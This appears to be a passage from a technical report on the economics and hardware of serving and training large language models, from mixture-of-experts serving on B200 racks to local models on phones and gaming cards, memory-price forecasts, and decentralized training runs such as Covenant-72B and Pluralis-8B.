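| 1,024 | 100% | 671 GB | 0.7 GB |

Real routing is somewhat less spread out. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that a batch of 32 used about 50 to 60 percent of R1's experts.

Batching therefore reduces memory reads per token more slowly in a mixture-of-experts model like R1 than in a dense model. With 16 users, R1 still reads 17 GB per token, while a dense model with 37 billion parameters would read 2.3 GB. To keep a B200's arithmetic units fully occupied, each expert needs about 280 tokens per step. Each expert gets one in 32 of the batch's tokens on average, so the batch would need about 9,000 tokens, and running such a model cheaply takes many simultaneous users.

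### Spreading the experts over a rack

Patel and his co-authors explain how operators get batches that large. They spread one set of experts over many chips, and each chip also keeps its own copy of the other weights and handles attention for its own users. With 144 GB of usable memory per B200 and about 0.5 GB of cache for an 8,192-token conversation, the two group sizes compare as follows:

| | 8 chips | 64 chips |
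|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer on each chip | 32 | 4 |
| Weights on each chip | 98 GB | 27 GB |
| Memory left for caches on each chip | 46 GB | 117 GB |
| Conversations per chip | 91 | 235 |
| Tokens per expert in each step | 23 | 470 |

In both cases, a chip whose memory is full reads all 144 GB at every step. That takes 18 milliseconds and limits each user to 55 tokens per second. But a chip in the larger group serves 2.6 times as many users in that time as one in the smaller group.

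The arrangement needs a lot of bandwidth between chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calculates that, for the V4-Pro model, each GB per second of link bandwidth can support 6.1 trillion operations per second. A B200 would therefore need about 730 GB per second at its 8-bit peak, and about 290 at 40 percent of that peak. NVLink provides 900 GB per second in each direction, while a scale-out adapter provides 50 to 100.

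Latency within a rack is a smaller problem. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) reports tests on a 72-GPU rack in which a round trip to the experts took 16.6 to 17.8 microseconds with one token per GPU, whether the group had 8 GPUs or 64. With 128 tokens per GPU, using 64 GPUs instead of 8 cut the time for an expert layer from 182 to 103 microseconds. With one token per GPU, the larger group didn't reduce the work, because each GPU still had to read roughly as many experts.

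*FastAFD* (2026) describes a further step, in which some GPUs hold only experts and the rest handle only attention. The attention GPUs then have more memory for caches, but the gain has to outweigh the cost of the extra GPUs.

### Separate chips for prefill and decode

When the same chips handle both prefill and decode, each new prompt interrupts answers already in progress. Many operators therefore use separate groups of chips for each phase. SemiAnalysis tested setups with four prefill groups per decode group for long prompts and large batches, and with one prefill group per four decode groups for fast answers to fewer users.

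The prefill chips have to send the finished cache to the decode chips. For R1 and an 8,192-token prompt, the cache is about 0.5 GB and takes 10 milliseconds to send over a 50 GB per second link. The transfer happens once per prompt, so the two groups don't need to share a scale-up network.

### Measured speed and cost

InferenceX is SemiAnalysis's public benchmark of AI hardware. Its second version, from February 2026, ran R1 on nearly 1,000 GPUs. At 60 tokens per second for each user, a GPU in a 72-GPU GB200 rack produced just under three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-GPU server. This is close to the 2.6 calculated above, although the number formats and lengths of text differed.

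At 130 tokens per second, the rack's advantage almost disappeared, and its tokens cost more. Such high speeds require small batches, which an eight-GPU server can handle just as well.

Faster answers cost more on any hardware. On B200s, increasing R1's output speed 2.5 times, from 50 to 125 tokens per second for each user, raised the cost about seven times, from about $0.56 to about $4 per million tokens. Patel and colleagues argue that the same trade-off explains Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price. R1 and Opus are different models, so the comparison supports the general explanation more than the exact numbers.

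Software can matter more than a new generation of chips. At 150 tokens per second per user, multi-token prediction cut R1's cost on a GB300 rack from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. Without it, the rack could reach that speed only with very small batches.

In the benchmark, a GPU in a GB300 rack produced up to 100 times as many tokens as an H100 when each user received 116 tokens per second. The newer chip used 4-bit numbers, while the H100 used 8-bit numbers. At a more ordinary 40 tokens per second for each user, the newer chips produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar.

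The benchmark used random text and disabled cache reuse between requests, so real services may have lower costs. But it also left out downtime and idle hours, which raise costs. Nvidia and AMD supplied hardware and helped tune the software, so the results are closer to what experts can achieve than to what a typical operator gets.

### Hardware and models that suit decode

Chipmakers have improved arithmetic much faster than memory. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold, according to Ma and Patterson of Google. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became about 35 percent more expensive per gigabyte from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary memory got cheaper until a shortage raised all memory prices in 2026. Language models outgrew the built-in memory of Groq's and Cerebras's chips, so both companies had to add external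 memory.

Ma and Patterson propose four directions for research:

| Direction | Expected gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| High Bandwidth Flash: stacks of flash, the storage used in phones and solid-state drives | About 10 times the capacity of HBM at similar bandwidth | Slow to begin a read, and repeated writing wears it out |
| Processing near memory: processors on separate chips close to the memory | 2 to 5 times the bandwidth per watt | Software must divide the model among the processors |
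| 3D stacking: memory and processor on top of each other | HBM's bandwidth for a half to a third of the power, or more bandwidth in a custom design | Cooling |
| Low-latency interconnect: fewer hops, and sums computed inside the network | Faster exchanges | Possibly less bandwidth |

Flash would suit weights, which don't change while a model is in use, but not the key-value cache, which changes with every token. It would reduce the number of chips a model needs more than it would speed up decode. A 512 GB flash stack with 1,638 GB per second of bandwidth takes 0.31 seconds to read in full, compared with 0.03 seconds for a 48 GB HBM stack with the same bandwidth. Flash would therefore best suit very large models that use few of their experts at each step.

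Model developers have cut the memory each conversation needs. With a cache like Llama's, a million tokens would take up more than 500 GB. DeepSeek reports that at this length its V4 models need about 2 percent as much memory as a common design that, like Llama's, uses eight keys and values of 128 numbers each. The V4 models merge the cache entries of neighboring tokens and use fewer bits for most of the numbers.

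Serving DeepSeek's next model also requires reading fewer weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters that uses at most 16 billion per token, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro. In DeepSeek's own tests, the new model came close to V4-Pro or beat it on several measures of reasoning and coding, but scored 45.2 to V4-Pro's 51.5 on a test of long documents.

### Many copies instead of one giant cluster

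The copies of a model that serve users don't exchange data with each other, so an operator can add capacity by running more copies, and a broken chip affects only the users of one copy.

Fast links are therefore necessary only within a copy of the model. A copy spans 16 H100s for Llama, at least 32 GPUs for prefill in DeepSeek-V3's published setup, and up to a full rack in the widest arrangements above. A fleet of 100,000 H100s could hold 6,250 copies of Llama and serve about 310,000 conversations of 8,192 tokens at once. That capacity would be nearly the same whether the fleet were in one building or spread across a hundred. The round trip through fiber adds 10 milliseconds for a user 1,000 kilometers away, but only once per request, not at each of the 252 exchanges per token.

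One reason to send a user's requests to the same site is that the site can reuse the cache from earlier requests. DeepSeek saves caches on disk so that a request beginning with text the system has already processed can skip most of prefill. A distant site would have to fetch the cache or compute it again.

### Agents and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is one of two uses that have made inference a large part of the demand for compute. A developer scores a model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is decode work, even though it is part of training. It can be inefficient because most attempts finish early and the last few long ones run in small batches. DeepSeek's engineers made expert layers up to 1.96 times as fast for this kind of work by overlapping communication with computation.

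The other is agents. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that agents' work now dominates the traffic of commercial inference services. Each step, such as calling a tool and reading the result, adds to a long prompt that is mostly unchanged from the step before. In the agent traffic they collected for a new version of InferenceX, more than 95 percent of the prompt text was already in the cache. Agents therefore need little prefill for the length of their prompts, but a lot of memory to store the caches.

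According to Li's November 2026 estimate, the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The estimate covers how many agents the chips could run if operators used them for that purpose, not how many they actually run.

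Memory production may limit how far this growth continues. Because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main bottleneck in chip production, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used expected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make. Those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models, or billions on cheaper ones, though delays in building data centers could hold back some of that capacity.

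In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) compares trends in demand and supply and finds that demand appears to be growing much faster. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Edelman and Emberson estimate that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. Li's figure for capacity implies a doubling every five and a half months. Researchers at a leading AI company aren't typical users, and their rate can't continue for long, because monthly doubling would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year.

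## What phones, laptops and gaming PCs can run

Data centers do most inference, but some developers publish open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download and run. Whether a home device can run them depends first on how much memory it has and then on how fast it can read that memory.

### Consumer devices and a data-center chip

| Device | Memory | Memory bandwidth | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Fastest link, each way | Power | Price |
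|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | 12 GB | about 80 GB/s | about 40 | about 0.2 GB/s (Wi-Fi) | about 5 W | about $1,000 |
| Good laptop | 32 GB | about 150 GB/s | about 120 | 5 GB/s (Thunderbolt) | about 45 W | about $1,500 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | about 250 | 25 GB/s (Ethernet) | 240 W | $4,000 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | about 840 | 64 GB/s (PCIe) | 575 W | $2,000 |
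| Nvidia B200, an accelerator | 180 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 4,500 | 900 GB/s (NVLink) | 1,000 W | $30,000–40,000 |

The phone and laptop rows give rough values for typical models. The prices date from before the memory shortage of 2026, and the B200 price is a range that Nvidia's chief executive gave in 2024. Makers' headline speeds are often hard to compare. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations per second, but that speed is for 4-bit numbers and includes the speedup from skipping zeros. The card's dense 8-bit speed, which excludes that speedup, is a quarter as high.

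The DGX Spark has unified memory, which means its main processor and GPU share one pool. Most laptops and Apple's desktops work this way too. A gaming card has its own memory, which is much faster but smaller.

Per dollar, the gaming card has about four times the B200's memory bandwidth and three times its arithmetic speed, excluding the cost of the rest of the computer. But each card has a sixth of the B200's memory and a fourteenth of its link speed, and does less work per watt.

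### Decode speed on a phone and on a gaming card

For a single user, decode speed can't exceed memory bandwidth divided by the bytes of active weights read per token. Home users usually store weights at about 4 bits each, which Epoch AI says takes 0.54 bytes per parameter on average.

K2 Horizon 3.7B, a small open-weight model, has 3.7 billion parameters and fits on a phone:

3.7 billion × 0.54 bytes = 2.0 GB

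80 GB per second ÷ 2.0 GB = 40 tokens per second.

Qwen3.8 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters and fits on an RTX 5090:

27 billion × 0.54 bytes = 14.6 GB

1,792 GB per second ÷ 14.6 GB = 123 tokens per second.

Both are faster than most people read. A phone can't sustain its top speed for long because it gets hot. Drawing 5 watts would also drain a typical phone battery in about four hours.

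Real speeds are somewhat lower than the formula's limits. The hardware site SpecPicks gives about 38 tokens per second for the earlier Qwen3.6 27B on an RTX 4090, the previous top gaming card, with weights stored at about 5 bits, while the formula allows about 52. Long conversations slow decode further, because the chip must also read the key-value cache. Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion parameters slow from 195 tokens per second with 4,000 tokens of text to 75 with 57,000 on the same card.

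Arithmetic speed matters more in prefill. At 40 percent of peak speed, the RTX 5090 would need about 1.3 seconds to read an 8,192-token prompt with Qwen3.8 27B, and the laptop about 9 seconds.

### Making a model fit

Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7. Four bits can represent 16 values, so the software can use steps of 0.1 and store a weight of 0.234 as 0.2. It also stores the step size for each group, so the average is 0.54 bytes per parameter rather than 0.5. Three bits can represent only eight values, so the steps and the rounding errors roughly double.

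At 16 bits, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 GB, too much for any gaming card. At 4 bits it takes up less than 15 GB, and decode can run almost four times as fast because the chip reads fewer bytes.

Estimates of the loss in quality are informal. The software developer laoujin (2026) puts it at 3 to 5 percent for a popular 4-bit format, while Intelligibberish puts it at about 5 percent for a 5-bit one. The loss varies with the model and the task.

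In distillation, a larger "teacher" model writes answers, often with its reasoning, and training makes a small "student" model more likely to produce the same text. In 2025 DeepSeek did this with R1 as the teacher and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the student. In Epoch AI's data, the distilled model scored 62 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 47 percent for Alibaba's chat version of Qwen2.5 32B.

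A small model distilled from a larger one can learn much of the larger model's way of solving problems, but it has fewer parameters in which to store facts. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, finds a strong relationship between the size of open-weight models and their accuracy on factual questions.

Owners of gaming PCs can also load only part of a mixture-of-experts model onto the card and leave the remaining experts in the PC's main memory. This costs speed but leaves the model's answers unchanged. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and takes up about 65 GB at 4 bits. If the card holds 24 GB of it, roughly 63 percent of the 6.5 GB needed for each token comes from main memory, at about 90 GB per second:

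4.1 GB ÷ 90 GB per second = 46 milliseconds.

The card reads its own share in just over a millisecond, so the PC could produce about 21 tokens per second. A card with room for the whole model could produce about 280. If the PC had to read the experts that don't fit on the card from a solid-state drive at 10 GB per second, the rate would drop to about two.

Developers can also shrink the model permanently. Multiverse Computing compressed OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 117 billion parameters to 59 billion, and the model's score on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index fell from 240 to 224.

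### The strongest models for each device

The Progress Index combines many tests into one estimate of general ability, statistically adjusting for how hard each test is. Its points aren't percentages. The scores below, from November 2026, come from three of the company's rankings, *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* and *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*. The speeds are upper limits from the decode formula.

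| Device | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Score | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | K2 Horizon 3.7B | 3.7 billion | 3.7 billion | 2 GB | 242 | 40 |
| Laptop | K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | 36 billion | 4 billion | 19 GB | 281 | 69 |
| DGX Spark | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 12 billion | 65 GB | 284 | 42 |
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 15 GB | 303 | 123 |
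| RTX 5090 | Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 33 billion | 18 GB | 306 | 101 |

A phone with 12 GB of memory could also hold K2 Horizon 7B, which scores 263, if the operating system and other apps leave about 4 GB free. It would run at half the speed of the smaller model.

The laptop and the DGX Spark have enough memory for the two models listed for the gaming card. But Qwen3.8 27B is dense, so the laptop would produce at most 10 tokens per second and the DGX Spark at most 19. A larger dense model would be very slow even on the DGX Spark, where Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion parameters, could reach only about 4 tokens per second. Mixture-of-experts models suit both machines because they use a lot of memory but read little of it for each token.

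None of the models with 40 to 150 billion parameters scores as high as the two that fit on a gaming card. In late 2026, the extra memory of a 128 GB desktop therefore allows longer conversations or higher precision, but not a higher score on this index. Small models have also improved quickly. K2 Horizon 3.7B scores about the same as gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with more than 30 times as many parameters.

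The scores probably overstate what these devices can do, because testers usually run models at higher precision than 4 bits.

### How long the frontier takes to reach a home computer

Epoch AI estimates that models running on a single top gaming card match the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. To reach this estimate, its researchers first worked out the largest model that fits on a card:

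memory used = weights + key-value cache + overhead.

They assumed 4-bit weights, a 6.6 GB cache for 8,000 tokens, and 2 GB of overhead. Under these assumptions, the largest model that fits has about 27 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the RTX 5090. They then collected the scores of the best open-weight models within these limits and fitted one trend line to those models and another to frontier models. They measured the average gap between the lines in months.

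| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, votes by users who compare two answers | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest on the only measure based on people's preferences, but home models were also catching up there, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

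The data end in August 2025, and Epoch AI hasn't extended them. Later results fit the estimate. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that by April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 matched GPT-5 at medium reasoning on the Intelligence Index. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in August 2026, one point behind open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Claude Fable 5 led the index in June with 64.9, but Artificial Analysis revises the index from time to time, so scores from different months may not be directly comparable.

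Osman (2026) predicted in a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, that a single RTX 5090 would match the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. The August score makes that forecast look too cautious, since by this one measure the card had nearly matched GLM-5.2 within the year.

Phones are further behind. Tunguz (2026) estimates in *Pocket Power* that they lag by 23 months, the time between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a phone-sized model that he says matches GPT-4o. Tunguz is an investor, and a comparison of two models is much weaker evidence than a trend.

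### Equal scores and equal usefulness

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimize small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The best evidence for this concern comes from tests of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer, so a negative score means more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 (medium) scored −10 and Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, although the two models scored equally on the Intelligence Index. The larger Qwen3.5 397B scored −30, and Claude Fable 5 scored 40.

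The small models are competitive at some tasks. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on a set of tests in which models use tools to carry out tasks, while GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 46. A model that can search the web or read a user's files also needs to store fewer facts in its parameters. Someone who wants help with code may therefore notice a much smaller gap than someone who asks about history.

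Users also disagree about how much of Qwen3.8's score comes from very long reasoning. In *Bench maxed*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one user complains that Alibaba made the model's longest reasoning mode the default, which raises its scores but slows each answer. Another replies that the model is simply better and calls the past 12 hours "life changing". Artificial Analysis' figures support part of the complaint. The model scores 303 in its longest mode, 283 in its low mode and 262 with no reasoning. It remains strong for its size in every mode, but home users have to wait longer for the last 20 points. An answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes nearly three minutes on an RTX 5090 at 123 tokens per second, and more than half an hour on the laptop.

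Long reasoning also needs memory. Epoch AI estimates that the cache grows from 6.6 GB to 15 GB at 20,000 tokens. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 would shrink from about 40 billion parameters to 25 billion. The reduction is smaller for newer models with more compact caches.

Mainelli and Ma (2026) conclude in *Agents at the Edge*, an IDC market research presentation, that the first wave of AI devices shifted little inference from the cloud. Cloud models remained far better, running models locally hadn't produced the expected savings, and many software companies never adapted their programs to the new chips.

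### Why one user leaves a card idle

When an RTX 5090 runs Qwen3.8 27B for one person, it spends about 8 milliseconds per token reading weights and 0.06 milliseconds doing the 54 billion arithmetic operations. Its arithmetic units are therefore in use less than 1 percent of the time, even while the GPU is generating an answer.

Data centers use large batches to keep their chips' arithmetic units busy, but a gaming card has little memory for them. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, an RTX 5090 with Qwen3.8 loaded can hold the caches of only two 8,000-token conversations. A person who runs several agents at once can form a small batch if the model's cache is compact. Speculative decoding or multi-token prediction can also use some of the idle arithmetic capacity.

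The card also sits unused for most of the day. Someone who generates 100,000 tokens a day uses it for about 14 minutes at full speed.

These idle hours and tiny batches make the gaming card more expensive per token than a B200, despite its lower price. In the 64-chip arrangement for DeepSeek R1 described above, each B200 could serve 235 conversations at up to 55 tokens per second, or about 13,000 tokens per second in total. That is roughly 100 times the gaming card's 123 tokens per second, for 15 to 20 times the price, and R1 is larger than the model the card runs.

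### Pooling home machines

People who want to run a larger model can join several machines, which works fairly well within one home. *The Hardware Stood Still*, ailocal's newsletter for hobbyists, describes readers who connect several ordinary computers because single-machine memory has stalled at 128 GB. Two DGX Sparks joined by their 25 GB per second link have 256 GB of memory, enough for a 4-bit model of about 400 billion parameters.

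Joining machines in different homes is much slower. Petals, a project of the BigScience research workshop, lets volunteers each load some of a model's layers. A user's token passes through one volunteer's layers, then travels over the internet to the next volunteer's, as in pipeline parallelism. BigScience's *Petals* page reports up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and up to 4 for Falcon (180 billion). Both models date from 2023, and a single gaming card can now run better models many times faster.

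When a model's layers are split across gaming PCs in different homes, the delay per token grows with the number of homes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 864 GB at 4 bits, so the model would need 36 PCs if each RTX 5090 held 24 GB. If each hop between PCs took 10 milliseconds, each token would take at least 360 milliseconds, and a user would get fewer than three tokens per second. The chain could serve many users at once, since each PC can work on a different user's token, but none of them would get faster answers. If an owner switched off a PC, the chain would stop until another machine loaded the missing layers.

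Several start-ups therefore focus on small models. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*, from September 2026, describes Far Labs of Abu Dhabi and Evolving Edge of Austin, which pay PC owners to run other people's requests. If a model fits on one card, a company can send the whole request to one home and avoid slow exchanges between machines. Far Labs can also split a model over several machines, and claims a latency of 100 milliseconds or less. It made this claim before launching its service, so Petals' older results are still the better evidence on the speed of split models.

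The potential supply is also uncertain. HackerNoon's article on Far Labs' network puts the number of idle consumer GPUs at more than 100 million, while HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI* estimates 3 billion idle GPUs for the same project. Existing networks are far smaller. Salad, an established company, lists more than 60,000 GPUs in use each day. Even if all 60,000 were RTX 5090s, they would equal about 25,000 H100s, less than 2 percent of Colossus 2.

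Other companies want to install new hardware in homes. Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?* describes a plan for household computing nodes called XFRA. An expert quoted in the article says the nodes would work poorly if operators ran them just like a data center, but answering separate requests needs little coordination between homes.

### The memory shortage and device prices

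Consumer devices compete with data centers for memory chips. According to IDC's forecast from early December 2026, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now account for about half of the available capacity for DRAM, the main memory of phones and PCs, and NAND, the flash chips that store their files (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
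| Average smartphone price | +28.7% | +16.5%, to $682 |
| Smartphone shipments | −14% | −12.6%, to 953 million |
| PC shipments | −13.9%, to 255 million | −11.2%, to 227 million |

Together, the two increases would raise the average smartphone price by half, from about $455 in 2025. IDC also expects PC prices to rise 15.7 percent in 2027.

Part of the rise in the average price comes from manufacturers shipping fewer cheap phones, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). If a shop sells one phone for $150 and another for $750, the average is $450. If it stops selling the cheaper one, the average rises to $750 even though no price has changed. IDC expects manufacturers to ship 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. It also expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10 to 30 percent, so buyers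 will pay more for comparable phones.

IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028, because manufacturers will probably send memory from new factories to AI and servers first. Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that analysts don't expect PC sales to rebound even if demand for AI cools.

The memory shortage makes local AI especially expensive, because larger models need more memory. Epoch AI lists better GPUs, distillation and the growth of open-weight models among the reasons frontier performance has reached home computers so quickly. If memory stays scarce until 2028, further gains on home computers will have to come mostly from better small models.

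## Training over the public internet and on home computers

A start-up can send different prompts to separate gaming PCs because the PCs don't need to exchange data with each other. PCs that train one model together must exchange data over home internet connections, which are slow.

To repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B at home, volunteers would need roughly 38,000 RTX 5090 gaming cards to match the 16,000 H100s that Meta used, since each card has about 42 percent of an H100's 8-bit speed. The gaming cards would have nearly as much memory in total and cost $76 million, compared with $400 million for the H100s at $25,000 each. Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) made a similar comparison in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*. A hundred thousand desktops at $2,500 each cost the same as a $250 million server cluster but have far more arithmetic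 speed.

Home users typically upload about 60 megabits per second (Mb/s), according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In Meta's layout, eight chips share each layer, and each one has about 2 milliseconds to send 470 MB. Over a home connection, this takes about a minute:

470 MB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 60 Mb/s = 63 seconds.

Each chip takes part in 512 of these exchanges per training step, so a step would take about nine hours instead of six seconds.

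Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, but a much larger one. Epoch AI calculates how long it would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, if contributors exchanged full 32-bit gradients at every step:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mb/s = 8 days per step

235,000 steps × 8 days = about 5,000 years.

Home computers are also unreliable. Ryabinin and Gusev expect 5 to 20 percent of volunteers' machines to fail at least once a day. At that rate, a network of 38,000 PCs would have a failure every 11 to 45 seconds, compared with one every 18 minutes in Meta's cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

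Volunteers have done very large calculations of other kinds. In 2019 the computers in Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, were together about as fast as the world's fastest supercomputer. Each volunteer's machine simulates a protein for a while and sends back the result, without waiting for any other machine.

There seems to be no sound current estimate of how much compute all consumer devices have. *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10²¹. This rough figure is based on market revenue and includes both consumer and data-center chips. It is also hard to convert into H100s because it uses peak 32-bit speeds. It equals about 4 million H100s at their 16-bit speed, but about 60 million at their ordinary 32-bit speed. Epoch AI's newer chip counts leave out Nvidia's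 gaming cards.

### Sending only the largest changes

Methods such as DiLoCo make exchanges less frequent, and gradient compression makes each one smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a method called SparseLoCo, which does both:

1. Each contributor trains a copy of the model for 30 steps and calculates how much each parameter has changed.
2. The contributor's software adds the changes it didn't send in earlier rounds, reduced by 5 percent per round.
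3. It divides the totals into blocks of 4,096 numbers and picks the 64 largest in each block, ignoring their signs.
4. It rounds each of these to 2 bits and sends it with a 12-bit label that gives its position in the block.
5. It stores everything it didn't send, including the rounding errors, for the next round.

Engineers call the last step error feedback. As formulas, the method is:

total = 0.95 × stored changes + new changes

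message = the largest totals, rounded

new stored changes = total − message.

Suppose a contributor can send only one of three changes, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. The software sends 0.9 and stores the other two. If the next changes are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, adding the stored ones gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 (ignoring the 5 percent reduction), so the software sends 0.7. Without error feedback it would send only 0.3, and the earlier 0.4 would never reach the other contributors.

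The block sizes determine how much the method saves:

uncompressed block = 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

compressed block = 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits

131,072 ÷ 896 = 146.

Because contributors exchange data only once every 30 steps, they send about 4,400 times less than if they sent 32-bit gradients at every step.

### Covenant-72B

The company Covenant AI used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, and published the result in March 2026. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the compute:

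6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion = 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

This is about 1/80 of Llama 3.1 405B's total and 1/1,000 of Grok 4's. An average of about 17 contributors took part in each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

Lidin and colleagues compare the model with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center, and with INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

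| Test | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous words) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B roughly matches Llama 2 70B on the first two tests and trails it on the other two. Llama 2 trained on nearly twice as much text, but Covenant-72B had newer and better-filtered data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and frontier models had long since overtaken it.

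The reported communication time seems inconsistent with the reported connection speeds. Lidin and colleagues say that contributors trained for 20 minutes at a time and then needed 70 seconds to exchange messages, with connections limited to 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. But each compressed message is about 2 GB, so with 20 contributors, each one has to download 19 messages, which takes about 10 minutes at 500 Mb/s. The chips would then be idle at least a third of the time, not 5.5 percent. The 70 seconds would fit much better if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast.

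Home users couldn't have joined in any case, because every contributor had to store a full copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a copy takes 1,152 GB, which would fill the memory of 36 RTX 5090s. Covenant AI therefore required at least eight B200s, which together cost about $50 an hour to rent.

### Splitting the model among contributors

If each contributor holds only a few layers, nobody needs room for the whole model. But the contributors then have to pass activations along the pipeline for every microbatch. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how the start-up Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, in this way. The model represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers:

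4,096 tokens × 5,120 numbers × 32 bits = 671 megabits.

Sending this takes 3.4 seconds at 200 Mb/s, while a contributor's GPU typically took about 0.3 seconds to process the same text.

Pluralis cut the traffic by a factor of 100 by changing the model. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its result to the token's list of 5,120 numbers and can change each one independently. In Pluralis-8B, each layer can add only combinations of about 51 fixed patterns shared by all layers. The sender transmits how much of each pattern the list contains, and the receiver uses those amounts to rebuild all 5,120 numbers. The gradients sent back follow the same patterns, so they can be compressed the same way.

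The receiver's reconstruction is lossless, but the restriction leaves the model with less freedom. An unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion parameters.

Larger models are easier to split across computers. Doubling the number of values that represent each token doubles the traffic between computers but quadruples the arithmetic, so contributors need half as much bandwidth for the same amount of computation.

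### Orion-100B

Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a test by the company Macrocosmos with a much larger model, one with 100 billion parameters. Macrocosmos divided the model into 16 stages and ran three copies of each, using 48 separate Nvidia A100s in five US data centers. Compression reduced each transfer between stages from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB, a factor of 64.

Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days to save money. By then the model had trained on 1.1 billion tokens:

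6 × 100 billion × 1.1 billion = 6.6 × 10²⁰ operations.

That is about 700 times less than Covenant-72B's total. At the same pace, Orion would need more than five years to train on 1.1 trillion tokens. The run is therefore evidence of how fast such a network can work, but it provides little evidence of how good the finished model would be.

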